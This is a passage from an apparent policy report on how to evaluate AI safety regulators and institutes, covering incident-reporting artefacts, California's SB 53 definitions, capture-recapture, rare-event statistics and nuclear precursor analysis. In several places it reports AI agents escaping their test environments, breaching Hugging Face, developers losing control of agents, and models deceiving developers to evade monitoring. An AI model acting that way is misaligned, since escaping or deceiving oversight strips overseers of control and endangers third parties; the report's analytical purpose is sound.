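| 50% | 80 | −20% |
| 60% | 67 | −33% |

Comparing with a country that has no regulator doesn't correct for a change in reporting. Suppose that after a regulator is set up, harms fall by 20 but reports rise by 20. If a neighbour without a regulator has 100 harms and 20 reports in both years, difference-in-differences gives an effect of +20 reports, while the true effect is 20 fewer harms. The parallel trends assumption has to hold for detection and reporting as well as for harm, and a body that requires reports violates it by design. Growth in the use of AI also raises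 the count, but that is a separate problem.

A law may be intended to increase reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, co-written by Ziosi, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, a jump in reports during the first year is good news, but reports are an output, and an increase in them doesn't show that outcomes improved.

### What three American states require

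SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out the definition. An event counts if:

- someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
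- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

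The reporting requirement leaves out a lot. Late amendments narrowed some of the categories to events that cause harm. If nobody were injured, the first category would exclude the theft of the weights of the world's most capable model, and the second would exclude an unsupervised cyberattack that cost $900 million. Reporting is voluntary for incidents involving models below the law's computing threshold.

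The Hugging Face breach showed how high the reporting threshold is. The state said that the breach did not meet it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI concluded that three of the four categories did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and none of these events triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An evaluator relying only on legally required reports could therefore count zero incidents in a summer when three developers disclosed that their models had escaped.

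New York shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is nearly the same as California's, but the deadlines differ more than the definitions do.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
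|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Sources appear to differ on when the Illinois reporting duty begins. Morrison Foerster gives no separate date for it, which suggests January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to list it among the duties that begin in January 2028. An evaluator who picked the wrong year would put the break in the time series in the wrong place.

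Changing a reporting deadline can change the number of reports even when the number of incidents stays the same. Suppose developers discover ten incidents a month and always report on the last permitted day. If California cut its deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, its office would receive the last 15 days' worth of old incidents and 28 days' worth of new ones in the first month. That is 43 days' worth of reports in a 30-day month, or about 14 reports instead of ten. The count would return to ten the next month. Counting incidents by the date they happened avoids this temporary increase, and all three states require that date in the report.

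Incident counts also depend on where reports go. In California, the urgent 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, so an evaluator has to check that the state's total includes those cases. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require any reports to California. If Congress created such a rule, California's count could drop to zero with no change in harm.

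### A series that may break in its second year

California has not yet published a count of the reports it has received. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. Illinois will publish its first summary in 2029.

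California's summary will cover the incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous summary. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. If it had more staff in 2028 than in 2027, it could review more of the public's reports, and the number of incidents in the summary would rise for that reason alone.

The definition will probably change as well. In September 2026 Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on widening the reporting duty to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his panel recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting" into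 law. OpenAI also wants the law to cover attacks that get past another company's security and expose its confidential information.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how large the break could be. The complaint alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. Perhaps none of those events was reportable under the 2026 definition, but most might be under a wider one. A naive comparison of 2026 with 2028 would then show a sharp rise in reported incidents after California strengthened its law.

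In the same episode, the share of incidents detected changed for reasons unrelated to any regulator. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Since then, the company and outside researchers have both found more incidents. Some of those may be new, but people have also been looking harder.

At the federal level, reporting has already fallen rather than risen. In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISSI, the American testing centre, had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press. A chart of its published assessments per quarter now falls to zero, but the centre may still be testing, so the zero is a missing value. The published reports also can't show whether models became safer or more dangerous after they stopped, which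 is when a before-and-after study would need them most.

### Maternal deaths and a checkbox

Changing a form can change even the number of deaths recorded. American death certificates often failed to mention that a woman had recently been pregnant, so officials added a checkbox for it to the standard form in 2003. The states adopted the new form one at a time, the last in 2017. The recorded rate of maternal deaths rose as they did, and the change eventually doubled it.

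The National Center for Health Statistics published no official national maternal mortality rate for more than a decade because the series was so hard to interpret. When it resumed in 2020, it reported 17.4 deaths per 100,000 live births for 2018. It also calculated the 2018 rate using its 2002 method, from before the pregnancy checkbox, and got 8.7, compared with 8.9 in 2002. The apparent rise over those sixteen years disappeared when the method was held constant.

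Some of the extra deaths were real ones that the old form had missed, and others were mistakes. In Texas, officials had recorded 147 maternal deaths in 2012. Researchers who compared the certificates with other records, such as birth certificates and medical files, could confirm only 56. The identity at the start of this section leaves such errors out, so it needs another term:

reports = harms × share detected × share reported + false reports

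A body that shortens deadlines or raises penalties for not reporting can lead companies to report more doubtful cases to be safe. The Illinois rule probably has some of this effect, because its deadline starts once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

When states added a pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates, the jump in each state's recorded maternal mortality rate was a good estimate of the checkbox's effect on reporting. Because states adopted it at different times, statisticians could measure that effect and subtract it. A careless evaluator could have run a difference-in-differences study on the same states and concluded that the checkbox caused maternal deaths.

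### Web traffic that may only have gone unrecorded

A rule can also reduce how much gets recorded. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, made it harder for websites to track visitors without permission. In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver (2024) studied 1,084 firms that used Adobe's software to measure their websites. After enforcement began in May 2018, the page views and sales recorded from EU users both fell by about 12% compared with the same period a year earlier.

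Adobe's software can only record visitors whose data it may collect, so the fall could mean fewer visits or fewer recorded visits. If visits had stayed the same and 12% of them had gone unrecorded, the websites would have lost data but no traffic. If 5% had gone unrecorded, real traffic would have fallen by 1 − 0.88 ÷ 0.95, or about 7%. Sales figures don't settle the question, because the same software recorded them. Goldberg and his co-authors argued that both happened, with some visitors refusing to be recorded and some traffic disappearing as firms cut back on marketing that relied on personal data.

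The sales figures could have been checked against a source that doesn't depend on consent, such as the firms' own bank receipts. Evaluators of AI bodies may face the same difficulty. If a privacy regulator made chatbot companies delete conversations after a week, the companies would detect less misuse, so recorded misuse would fall.

### New York City's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that screens job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires.

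If few employers publish anything, this might mean widespread violation, or that few use tools the law covers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software, and one that decides it doesn't has nothing to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

The city's enforcement recorded far fewer problems than a later state audit did. The responsible agency received two complaints in two years, and it checked 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the same 32 companies that found at least 17 potential violations. His auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right agency.

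If all 17 were genuine violations and included the one the agency found, the agency had detected about 6% of the violations in its own sample. The low number of complaints, two, is equally weak evidence of compliance, given what happened to the test calls. When a new enforcer reports a low count, an evaluator should therefore check how well it detects violations and receives complaints before concluding that firms are complying.

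SB 53 is open to the same doubt. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If California's first summary lists no incidents, the reason could be a quiet year, a high reporting threshold, or developers who did not report.

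### Databases built from the news

Public databases of AI incidents offer a record that no regulator controls. The AI Incident Database, whose editors work mostly from press coverage, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. It found 435 in one month at the start of 2026, and had averaged more than 300 a month for some time. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) takes both sets of figures from Stanford's AI Index.

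At 300 incidents a month, the OECD's monitor would record 3,600 in a year, about ten times as many as the other database. The two counts can't both be close to the number of harmful events, and there is no good reason to think that either is. Each database mostly measures what journalists write about, and each applies its own rule for what counts as an incident.

The rise of 55% could come from any of the terms in the identity. The database would show the same rise if harms had stayed level and newspapers had become 55% more likely to cover them. Coverage may instead have fallen. The AI Index reports that leading developers' average score for how much they disclose about their models fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with low scores for information about what happens after release. If outsiders can see less, 362 may be a smaller share of the total than 233 was.

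Another weakness is how databases decide what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, but a database would probably list it as one incident, just as it would a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy. An editor could record the 80 losses of control in California's lawsuit as one entry or as 80.

These databases are useful for judging a new body because they have entries from before it existed, which its own files can't have, and their definitions don't change when a legislature amends a law. But the body still affects what they record, because a fine, a lawsuit or a compulsory disclosure makes news, and the news becomes an entry. If a regulator published 30 incident summaries in its first year that no journalist would otherwise have found, the database would gain up to 30 incidents that year.

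An evaluator can partly correct for the new body's effect on reporting by excluding incidents that first came to light through it. Leaving out the latest months also helps, because database editors keep adding older incidents as they learn of them. Incident databases are more useful for finding cases and describing kinds of harm than for estimating an effect, and a change of 20% or 30% in their totals is not enough to show that a regulator worked or failed.

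### Keeping the count comparable

The simplest remedy is to use the same definition before and after the change, as the health statisticians did when they applied the 2002 method to 2018 data. If California widens its definition, its office could mark every report that would have qualified under the old one and publish both totals.

A fixed definition has to be sensible. In a 2024 study, K.S. Joseph and colleagues counted a maternal death only if the certificate also named pregnancy among the causes. They found almost no change over two decades, from 10.2 per 100,000 births in 1999–2002 to 10.4 in 2018–2021. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention objected that this method misses many real deaths. Both the finding and the objection can be right, because a count that misses the same share of deaths every year understates the level but still shows the trend. The old Californian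 definition, however, may give zero every year, which would be no use for measuring the level or the trend.

The office could instead apply the wider definition backwards, by asking developers to search their records for 2025 and 2026. This would give a longer series, but with a predictable bias. Developers that monitored their agents poorly in those years have incomplete records, so the early counts would be too low and the law would look less effective than it is.

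If the old and new reporting systems overlap, evaluators can convert the new counts to the old scale. Suppose the state runs both systems for six months, and the old one records 30 incidents while the new one records 75, or 2.5 times as many. If the new system records 60 in the next six months, the equivalent on the old scale is 60 ÷ 2.5 = 24, a fall of a fifth from 30. This assumes that the ratio stays at 2.5, which is doubtful while companies are still learning the new rules, so a longer overlap is better.

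Evaluators can also prefer outcomes that are hard to hide. Deaths are recorded on certificates, though the checkbox example shows that the recorded cause is less reliable. For AI, the useful distinction is whether an incident harmed anyone outside the company, because outside victims can report it themselves. Hugging Face, as the victim, announced its breach before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. A company can keep an escape inside its own test environment quiet for much longer. A count of attacks reported by victims would miss these internal escapes, but a new reporting duty on developers would affect it less than a count of developers' own reports.

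Auditing a random sample of sessions directly measures the share of incidents that get reported. Suppose a developer's agents run a million sessions in a year and the developer reports 500 incidents. An auditor reads 2,000 sessions chosen at random and finds four incidents. That implies about 2,000 incidents in total, of which the developer reported about a quarter. Because the estimate is based on only four incidents, its 95% range runs from about 550 to 5,100, so the developer may have reported anywhere from 10% to 90% of them. The auditor could get a more precise estimate by reading more sessions and sampling more heavily from the kinds that seem riskiest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

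Auditors also have to be free to find problems. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The governor's panel suggested that the state might assign evaluations itself. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the panel also proposed that auditors give regulators their unredacted findings, which would let the state compare the audits with what the developers had reported.

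### Estimating what nobody reported

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of incidents, including unreported ones, from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists devised it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

California's portal takes reports from developers and from the public, which gives two lists. Suppose developers report 60 incidents in a year, the public reports 40, and 12 incidents are on both lists. Developers therefore caught 12 of the public's 40, or 30%. If they caught 30% of all incidents, their 60 reports imply 200 in total. In general,

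estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. Here that is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so nobody reported the other 112. With an overlap this small, the margin of error is about 75 incidents either way.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Famous incidents usually break this assumption, because everybody reports them. Suppose that 100 of the 200 incidents are conspicuous and 100 are obscure:

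| | Incidents | On developers' list | On public's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 16 |

The lists are as long as before, but they share 16 incidents instead of 12, so the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 16 = 150 and misses a quarter of the incidents. It helps to split the incidents by severity or publicity first, because applying the formula to each kind separately gives the correct total, 100 + 100 = 200. But the estimate for the obscure group would rest on a single match, and one more match would halve it.

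Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If people don't bother to report incidents that a company has already announced, the overlap shrinks. An overlap of eight would give an estimate of 300 incidents.

Reports to California and New York would make a particularly bad pair. The same compliance team would write both, so they would overlap almost completely, and the formula would estimate that almost no incidents were missing, however many the team had failed to notice. Developers' reports and a news database are a better pair, as long as the database entries didn't come from the developers' own announcements.

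A constant bias matters less for comparisons over time. If the estimate is always a quarter too low, a fall from 200 incidents to 160 appears as a fall from 150 to 120, which is still 20%. But the bias could change if a new body alters the dependence between the lists, for example by publishing developers' reports that members of the public then submit again. Someone also has to match the two lists incident by incident. In California, the Office of Emergency Services is the obvious body to do that because the reports are confidential.

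## What can be learned when the harm to be prevented is rare?

Counting harms more accurately doesn't help evaluate an institution when the true count is nearly always zero. Most years would pass without an AI-enabled biological attack whether or not safety institutes existed, so a year without an attack is very weak evidence that an institute works.

Suppose a country without a regulator would suffer an AI catastrophe once every ten years on average, and a good regulator would halve that rate to once every twenty. If catastrophes strike independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of t quiet years, meaning years without a catastrophe, is e^(−λt). The chance of five quiet years is e^(−0.25), or 78%, if the regulator halved the risk, and e^(−0.5), or 61%, if it did nothing. Five quiet years are therefore only 1.28 times as likely if the regulator halved the risk as if it did nothing.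 Someone who started with even odds between the two should now put the chance that it halved the risk at 1.28 ÷ 2.28, or 56%, and would need 59 quiet years in total to reach 95%.

A catastrophe would also be weaker evidence against the regulator than most people would assume. If exactly one occurred during the five years, the odds that the regulator had halved the risk would be 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 to 1, so the probability would fall from 50% to 39%.

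Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes the "rule of three" for such cases. If an event has not occurred in n attempts, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This approximates the exact limit, which is found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. A country would therefore need about 60 years without the event to bring the upper limit on its yearly risk down to 5%. After five such years, the exact limit is 45%.

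A surgeon can collect 60 cases in months, but a country produces only one year of data each year. Pooling countries helps less than it seems to, because ten countries that use the same few models for six years do not provide 60 independent years of data.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three can also mislead when people use it to compare periods or policies. Suppose a country had two disasters in the 40 years before a regulator opened and none in the 40 years after. The earlier frequency is 5% a year, while the rule of three gives 7.5% for the later period. Someone who compared the two would conclude that the risk had risen, but only because the first figure is a best estimate and the second a pessimistic limit.

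Bayesian estimates avoid that mismatch but need a prior, a statement of what the evaluator believed beforehand. Two common priors meant to express ignorance put the yearly risk at 14% and 8% after five years without the harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using the available knowledge instead, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". If the evaluator estimated a risk of 1% a year from history, and gave that estimate as much weight as 100 years of data, five years without the harm would lower it only to 0.95%. Nearly all of the final estimate would come from the prior, so the evaluator should publish that prior.

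### When one event outweighs all the others

Losses from disasters are often heavy-tailed, which means that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common model is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss counted. If α = 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. Losses of $1 billion to $10 billion then add as much to the expected total as losses of $10 million to $100 million, although they happen a hundredth as often. When α is 1 or less, the expected loss has no finite value, and the average of past losses tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

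The rarity of a harm can mislead an evaluator. Suppose ordinary AI incidents cost a country $1 billion a year, and there is also a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion.

| | Loss in a year without a catastrophe | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No body | $1 billion | $11 billion |
| Body that halves ordinary incidents | $0.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Body that cuts the chance of catastrophe to 0.8% | $1 billion | $9 billion |

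Nine decades in ten would pass without a catastrophe. In those decades, a good before-and-after study would find an effect for the body that halved ordinary incidents and none for the other body, even though the other prevents four times as much expected loss. In a decade with a catastrophe, losses would average about $101 billion a year, which is also far from the expected loss.

### How the nuclear regulator scores near-misses

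According to *The fair reward problem* (2019), the absence of accidents is a poor and noisy measure of performance where accidents are rare, partly because a near-miss counts the same as an uneventful day. Precursors are more informative. These are events that complete part of the path to an accident, such as the failure of a backup generator.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed precursors since 1979. Reviewers of its first large risk study had recommended this in 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island the next year made it urgent. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) explains that the programme could start quickly because the law already required plants to report safety failures. He calls compliance "virtually absolute" because inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe.

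Analysts screen out the roughly 85% of reports that clearly don't matter. For the rest, they enter what actually failed into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is out for maintenance. Core damage would require the other generator to fail (say 3%), a steam-driven pump to fail (5%) and the crew not to restore power in time (20%). The conditional probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0003. Something similar happened at the Catawba plant in 1996, when operators took almost two and a half hours to connect the remaining generator. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage for that event at 0.002.

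Some faults are found without any emergency. If a broken generator raised the yearly chance of core damage from 1 to 5 in 100,000 and went unnoticed for 90 days, its score would be the added risk over those 90 days, about 1 in 100,000. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

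That document also lists every significant precursor since 1969. Adding up their probabilities gives the number of core-damage accidents to expect from such events.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.00 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2000–2024 | 1 | 0.006 |

Events in the first period should have produced about one accident, and one did happen, at Three Mile Island. The list leaves it out because the core was actually damaged. The match is an encouraging but weak check on the probabilities, because analysts scored the events after the accident and two events make up 70% of the total. One of the two was the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry.

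The fall since 1979 is very large, but it is hard to say how much of it is real, or how much the regulator caused. The NRC acknowledges that its simplified calculations before 1992 may have overstated some risks, and that its early screening missed failures that would count today. Sattison thought the methods had changed too much for anyone to infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports. The NRC credits its own initiatives and those of the plants, but cautions that precursor data should be only one input to such a judgement.

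The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) found no increasing trend in accident precursors over the previous ten years and took this as an indication that the agency's oversight "remain[s] effective". Without a counterfactual, this trend can't show that the oversight worked, since the plants might have stayed as safe with half as many inspectors.

The risk in the same report was heavy-tailed, with two of the 74 precursors in those ten years accounting for about 65% of the total. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the count by nearly half but the risk by less than a fifth, so an evaluator should track the sum of the probabilities as well as the number of events.

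Using precursors to judge a body also assumes that they share causes with accidents:

accident rate = Σ r_i × p_i

Suppose precursor i occurs at rate r_i and turns into an accident with probability p_i. If a regulator or institute halves every r_i without changing any p_i, it halves the rate of accidents that come from these precursors. The total accident rate falls by much less if most accidents have other causes.

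The nuclear record gives some support to the assumption. In September 1977 a pressure-relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and 18 months later the same kind of failure helped cause the accident at Three Mile Island. But analysts can only score routes to an accident that somebody has modelled. They began to include earthquake risk for all equipment failures in 2018, and high winds in 2020.

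### Which AI events could be precursors?

Plausible AI precursors include the theft of a model's weights, a universal jailbreak that defeats a released model's biological safeguards, an attempted attack that used AI and failed at a late step, and an agent escaping its test environment, as OpenAI's models did before breaching Hugging Face. The state laws don't require developers to report many of these, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that near-misses in general are poorly documented.

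Estimating the probability of these events is even harder. Nuclear engineers know what a reactor consists of and can list most of the ways it fails. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model because it operates in open-ended settings. They also point out that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the others.

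The estimated chance of a rare attack can depend heavily on whether its steps are assumed to be independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker with AI help has a 10% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. If instead an attacker who manages the first step has a 70% chance at each of the rest, it succeeds about once in 42. For the same number of attempts, a safety institute that blocked the first step would get credit for preventing about 2,400 times as many successful attacks under the second assumption.

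The closest thing to a conditional probability of harm for AI comes from biology, where *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates to turn a capability result into a risk. It considers AI that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. If an institute's tests led a company to remove half of that added risk, the institute would prevent 6,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody can check this figure against outcomes, so it is more useful for deciding which flaws to fix first than for measuring an institute's success.

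Crude models can be a reasonable start. The NRC's first models used two sets of standard diagrams for all American reactors. An AI body could begin by sorting events into bands by how many more failures would have led to serious harm, such as one or three, as long as it kept the bands fixed.

### Forecasts with and without the body

An evaluator can also ask people to estimate the risk directly. For example, a panel could forecast the chance that a human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, once assuming the UK institute continues and once assuming it closes in January 2027. The difference between the two forecasts is the institute's forecast effect on that risk.

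Researchers have tried this for policies in general. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. They could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Source of risk | Existing practices continue | "Pragmatic" mitigations |
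|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts evidently believe that policy can help a lot, but it is unclear which policy. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario in one sentence and acknowledged that respondents may have imagined different measures. The estimates also depend heavily on how the harm is defined and who is asked. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

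*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is a Forecasting Research Institute survey that included 46 biology and biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. The survey also covered how safeguards would change the risk, which is close to what an evaluation of a safety institute needs.

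Outcomes can hardly ever show which forecaster of a rare harm was right. If one forecaster gives the harm a 0.3% chance each year and another gives it 1.5%, a quiet year favours the first by only 1.012 to 1, and it would take about 250 quiet years to reach 20 to 1. The usual score for forecasts, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. After a quiet year, the two forecasters score 0.000009 and 0.000225, which are practically the same. When forecasts are paired, with one assuming the institute continues and the other assuming it closes, only one of the two can ever be scored.

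The usual remedy is to score people's forecasts on related questions that resolve sooner, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends. It cites a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015 that identified forecasters who did much better than the baseline. But it also cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and proven forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so a good record on other questions does not guarantee accurate forecasts about AI.

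The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* scored forecasts against a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that the outbreak risk would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI multiplied success by five.

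An evaluator could use the forecasters' link between the advantage and the risk of an outbreak to judge an institute. If the institute's tests led to safeguards that removed a fivefold advantage, the forecasters' reasoning implies that the institute halved the risk. A trial can measure the advantage, but its effect on the risk of an outbreak remains a matter of opinion.

The best argument for judging a body on forecasts is that judging it only on counts gives it a reason to work on common harms and neglect catastrophes, and governments can't wait 59 years before setting a budget. Forecasts can also be useful when they get the level of risk wrong. Jackson and colleagues observe that risk models may disagree about the expected damage but agree on which measures reduce it most.

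However, forecasters learn much of what they know about an institute from its own publications, so an institute could raise its forecast value by announcing frightening results without making anyone safer. This would be even easier if the institute picked its own panel. An outside organisation should therefore choose the panel, which should give both forecasts on the same day so that news about AI affects them equally.

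Even then, the verdict may depend on how much the institute lowered the risk, which cannot be checked by scoring. A 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 300 expected deaths a year. If the UK institute, which costs about $80 million a year, lowered that risk by a tenth, it would save 30 expected lives a year at about $2.7 million each, which most governments would consider good value. If it lowered the risk by a hundredth, each life would cost about $27 million.

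## Can the effect be traced through a body's individual findings?

Much of a safety institute's work consists of single cases that an evaluator can check against events, unlike forecasts of rare catastrophes. For example, testers find a flaw in a model and tell the developer, who then changes something. Process tracing means following one such case and asking what else could explain each step. Political scientists developed the method for events such as wars and revolutions, which often have no good comparison case.

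Contribution analysis is a related but less formal method. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, proposed it around 2000 for public programmes that governments could not run as experiments. The evaluator writes down how the programme is supposed to produce its results, lists rival explanations, gathers evidence on both, and revises the account where it is weak. The evaluator then judges whether the programme was one of the causes of a change, but does not estimate the size of its effect.

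### From access to a safer release

For a safety institute, the chain has five links.

| Link | Expected evidence if the institute mattered | Expected evidence if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Testers had the model or its safeguards weeks before release | Testers got them too late to change anything |
| Finding | The flaw was new to the developer | The developer or another tester had already recorded it |
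| Report | A dated report has enough detail to act on | The report was vague, or came after work on a fix had begun |
| Fix | The change addresses the flaw and follows soon after the report | The change was already on the developer's schedule |
| Safer release | The same attack fails on the released model, and similar attacks take longer | The attack or a close variant still works |

All five links have to hold. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each link, and the links are independent, they should be only 59% sure that all five hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

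Even a complete chain of evidence from a finding to a better outcome doesn't establish that the body caused the improvement, because the developer or another tester might have found the flaw in time anyway. The evaluator also needs evidence that they would not have.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the kinds of evidence that can test such a claim. In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the claim is true. Not finding it nearly rules the claim out, but finding it proves little. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Finding it nearly confirms the claim, but not finding it weakens the claim only slightly.

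Take the claim that a certain flaw would still have been in the released model if the institute had not existed. Call it C, and suppose the evaluator starts at 50%. After finding evidence E, the probability is

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) ÷ [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)]

The hoop test is whether the institute reported the flaw before the developer knew about it. The smoking gun is a record that every other tester finished work on the same version without finding the flaw. The probabilities in this table are invented.

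| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if C is true | Chance if C is false | P(C) if it turns up | P(C) if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute reported the flaw first (hoop) | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| All other testers missed it (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The hoop test is easy to pass because a body can make a discovery first even when other teams would have made it a day later. Smoking-gun evidence is often missing for reasons unrelated to the body's effect, such as testers having worked on different versions.

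Evaluators can combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C), but only if the pieces are independent. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of fixes that followed government testing. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to those accounts for the details, as does a NIST statement that attributes the improvements to the American centre's work in partnership with the UK institute. If a company's account has a ratio of 3, it raises a 50% belief to 75%. Treating that account and the two government statements as independent, each with a ratio of 3, would give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and raise the belief to 96%.

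### Flaws that developers fixed

Ministers have given few details. In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told an MP that the institute had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities that companies had addressed before release. He gave no count, so nobody can check the statement against individual cases.

Developers have published more. The main accounts from 2025 are Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. For 2026 there are OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, including the *GPT-5.6 System Card*.

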